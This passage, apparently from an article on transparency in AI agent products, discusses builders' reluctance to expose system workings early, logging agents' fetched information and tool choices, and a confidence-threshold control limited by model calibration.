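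Some thought it was too early to show users much of the system's inner workings. The "catch-22" in the title is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but potential customers first want proof that the system works. Developers may therefore put off adding transparency until something goes wrong, by which time the records they need may not exist.

One builder wanted a log to show what information the agents fetched, which tool they picked, and why they did each. A log can record the actions directly, but the reasons need the same tests as any other Level 2 explanation. Another builder described asking models to estimate their confidence in each reply, and was considering a control that would hide replies below a confidence level the user chose. The control would be only as reliable as the models' calibration. If a model were as overconfident as the car in the example, a user who asked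 for 90% confidence would get replies that were right 75% of the time.
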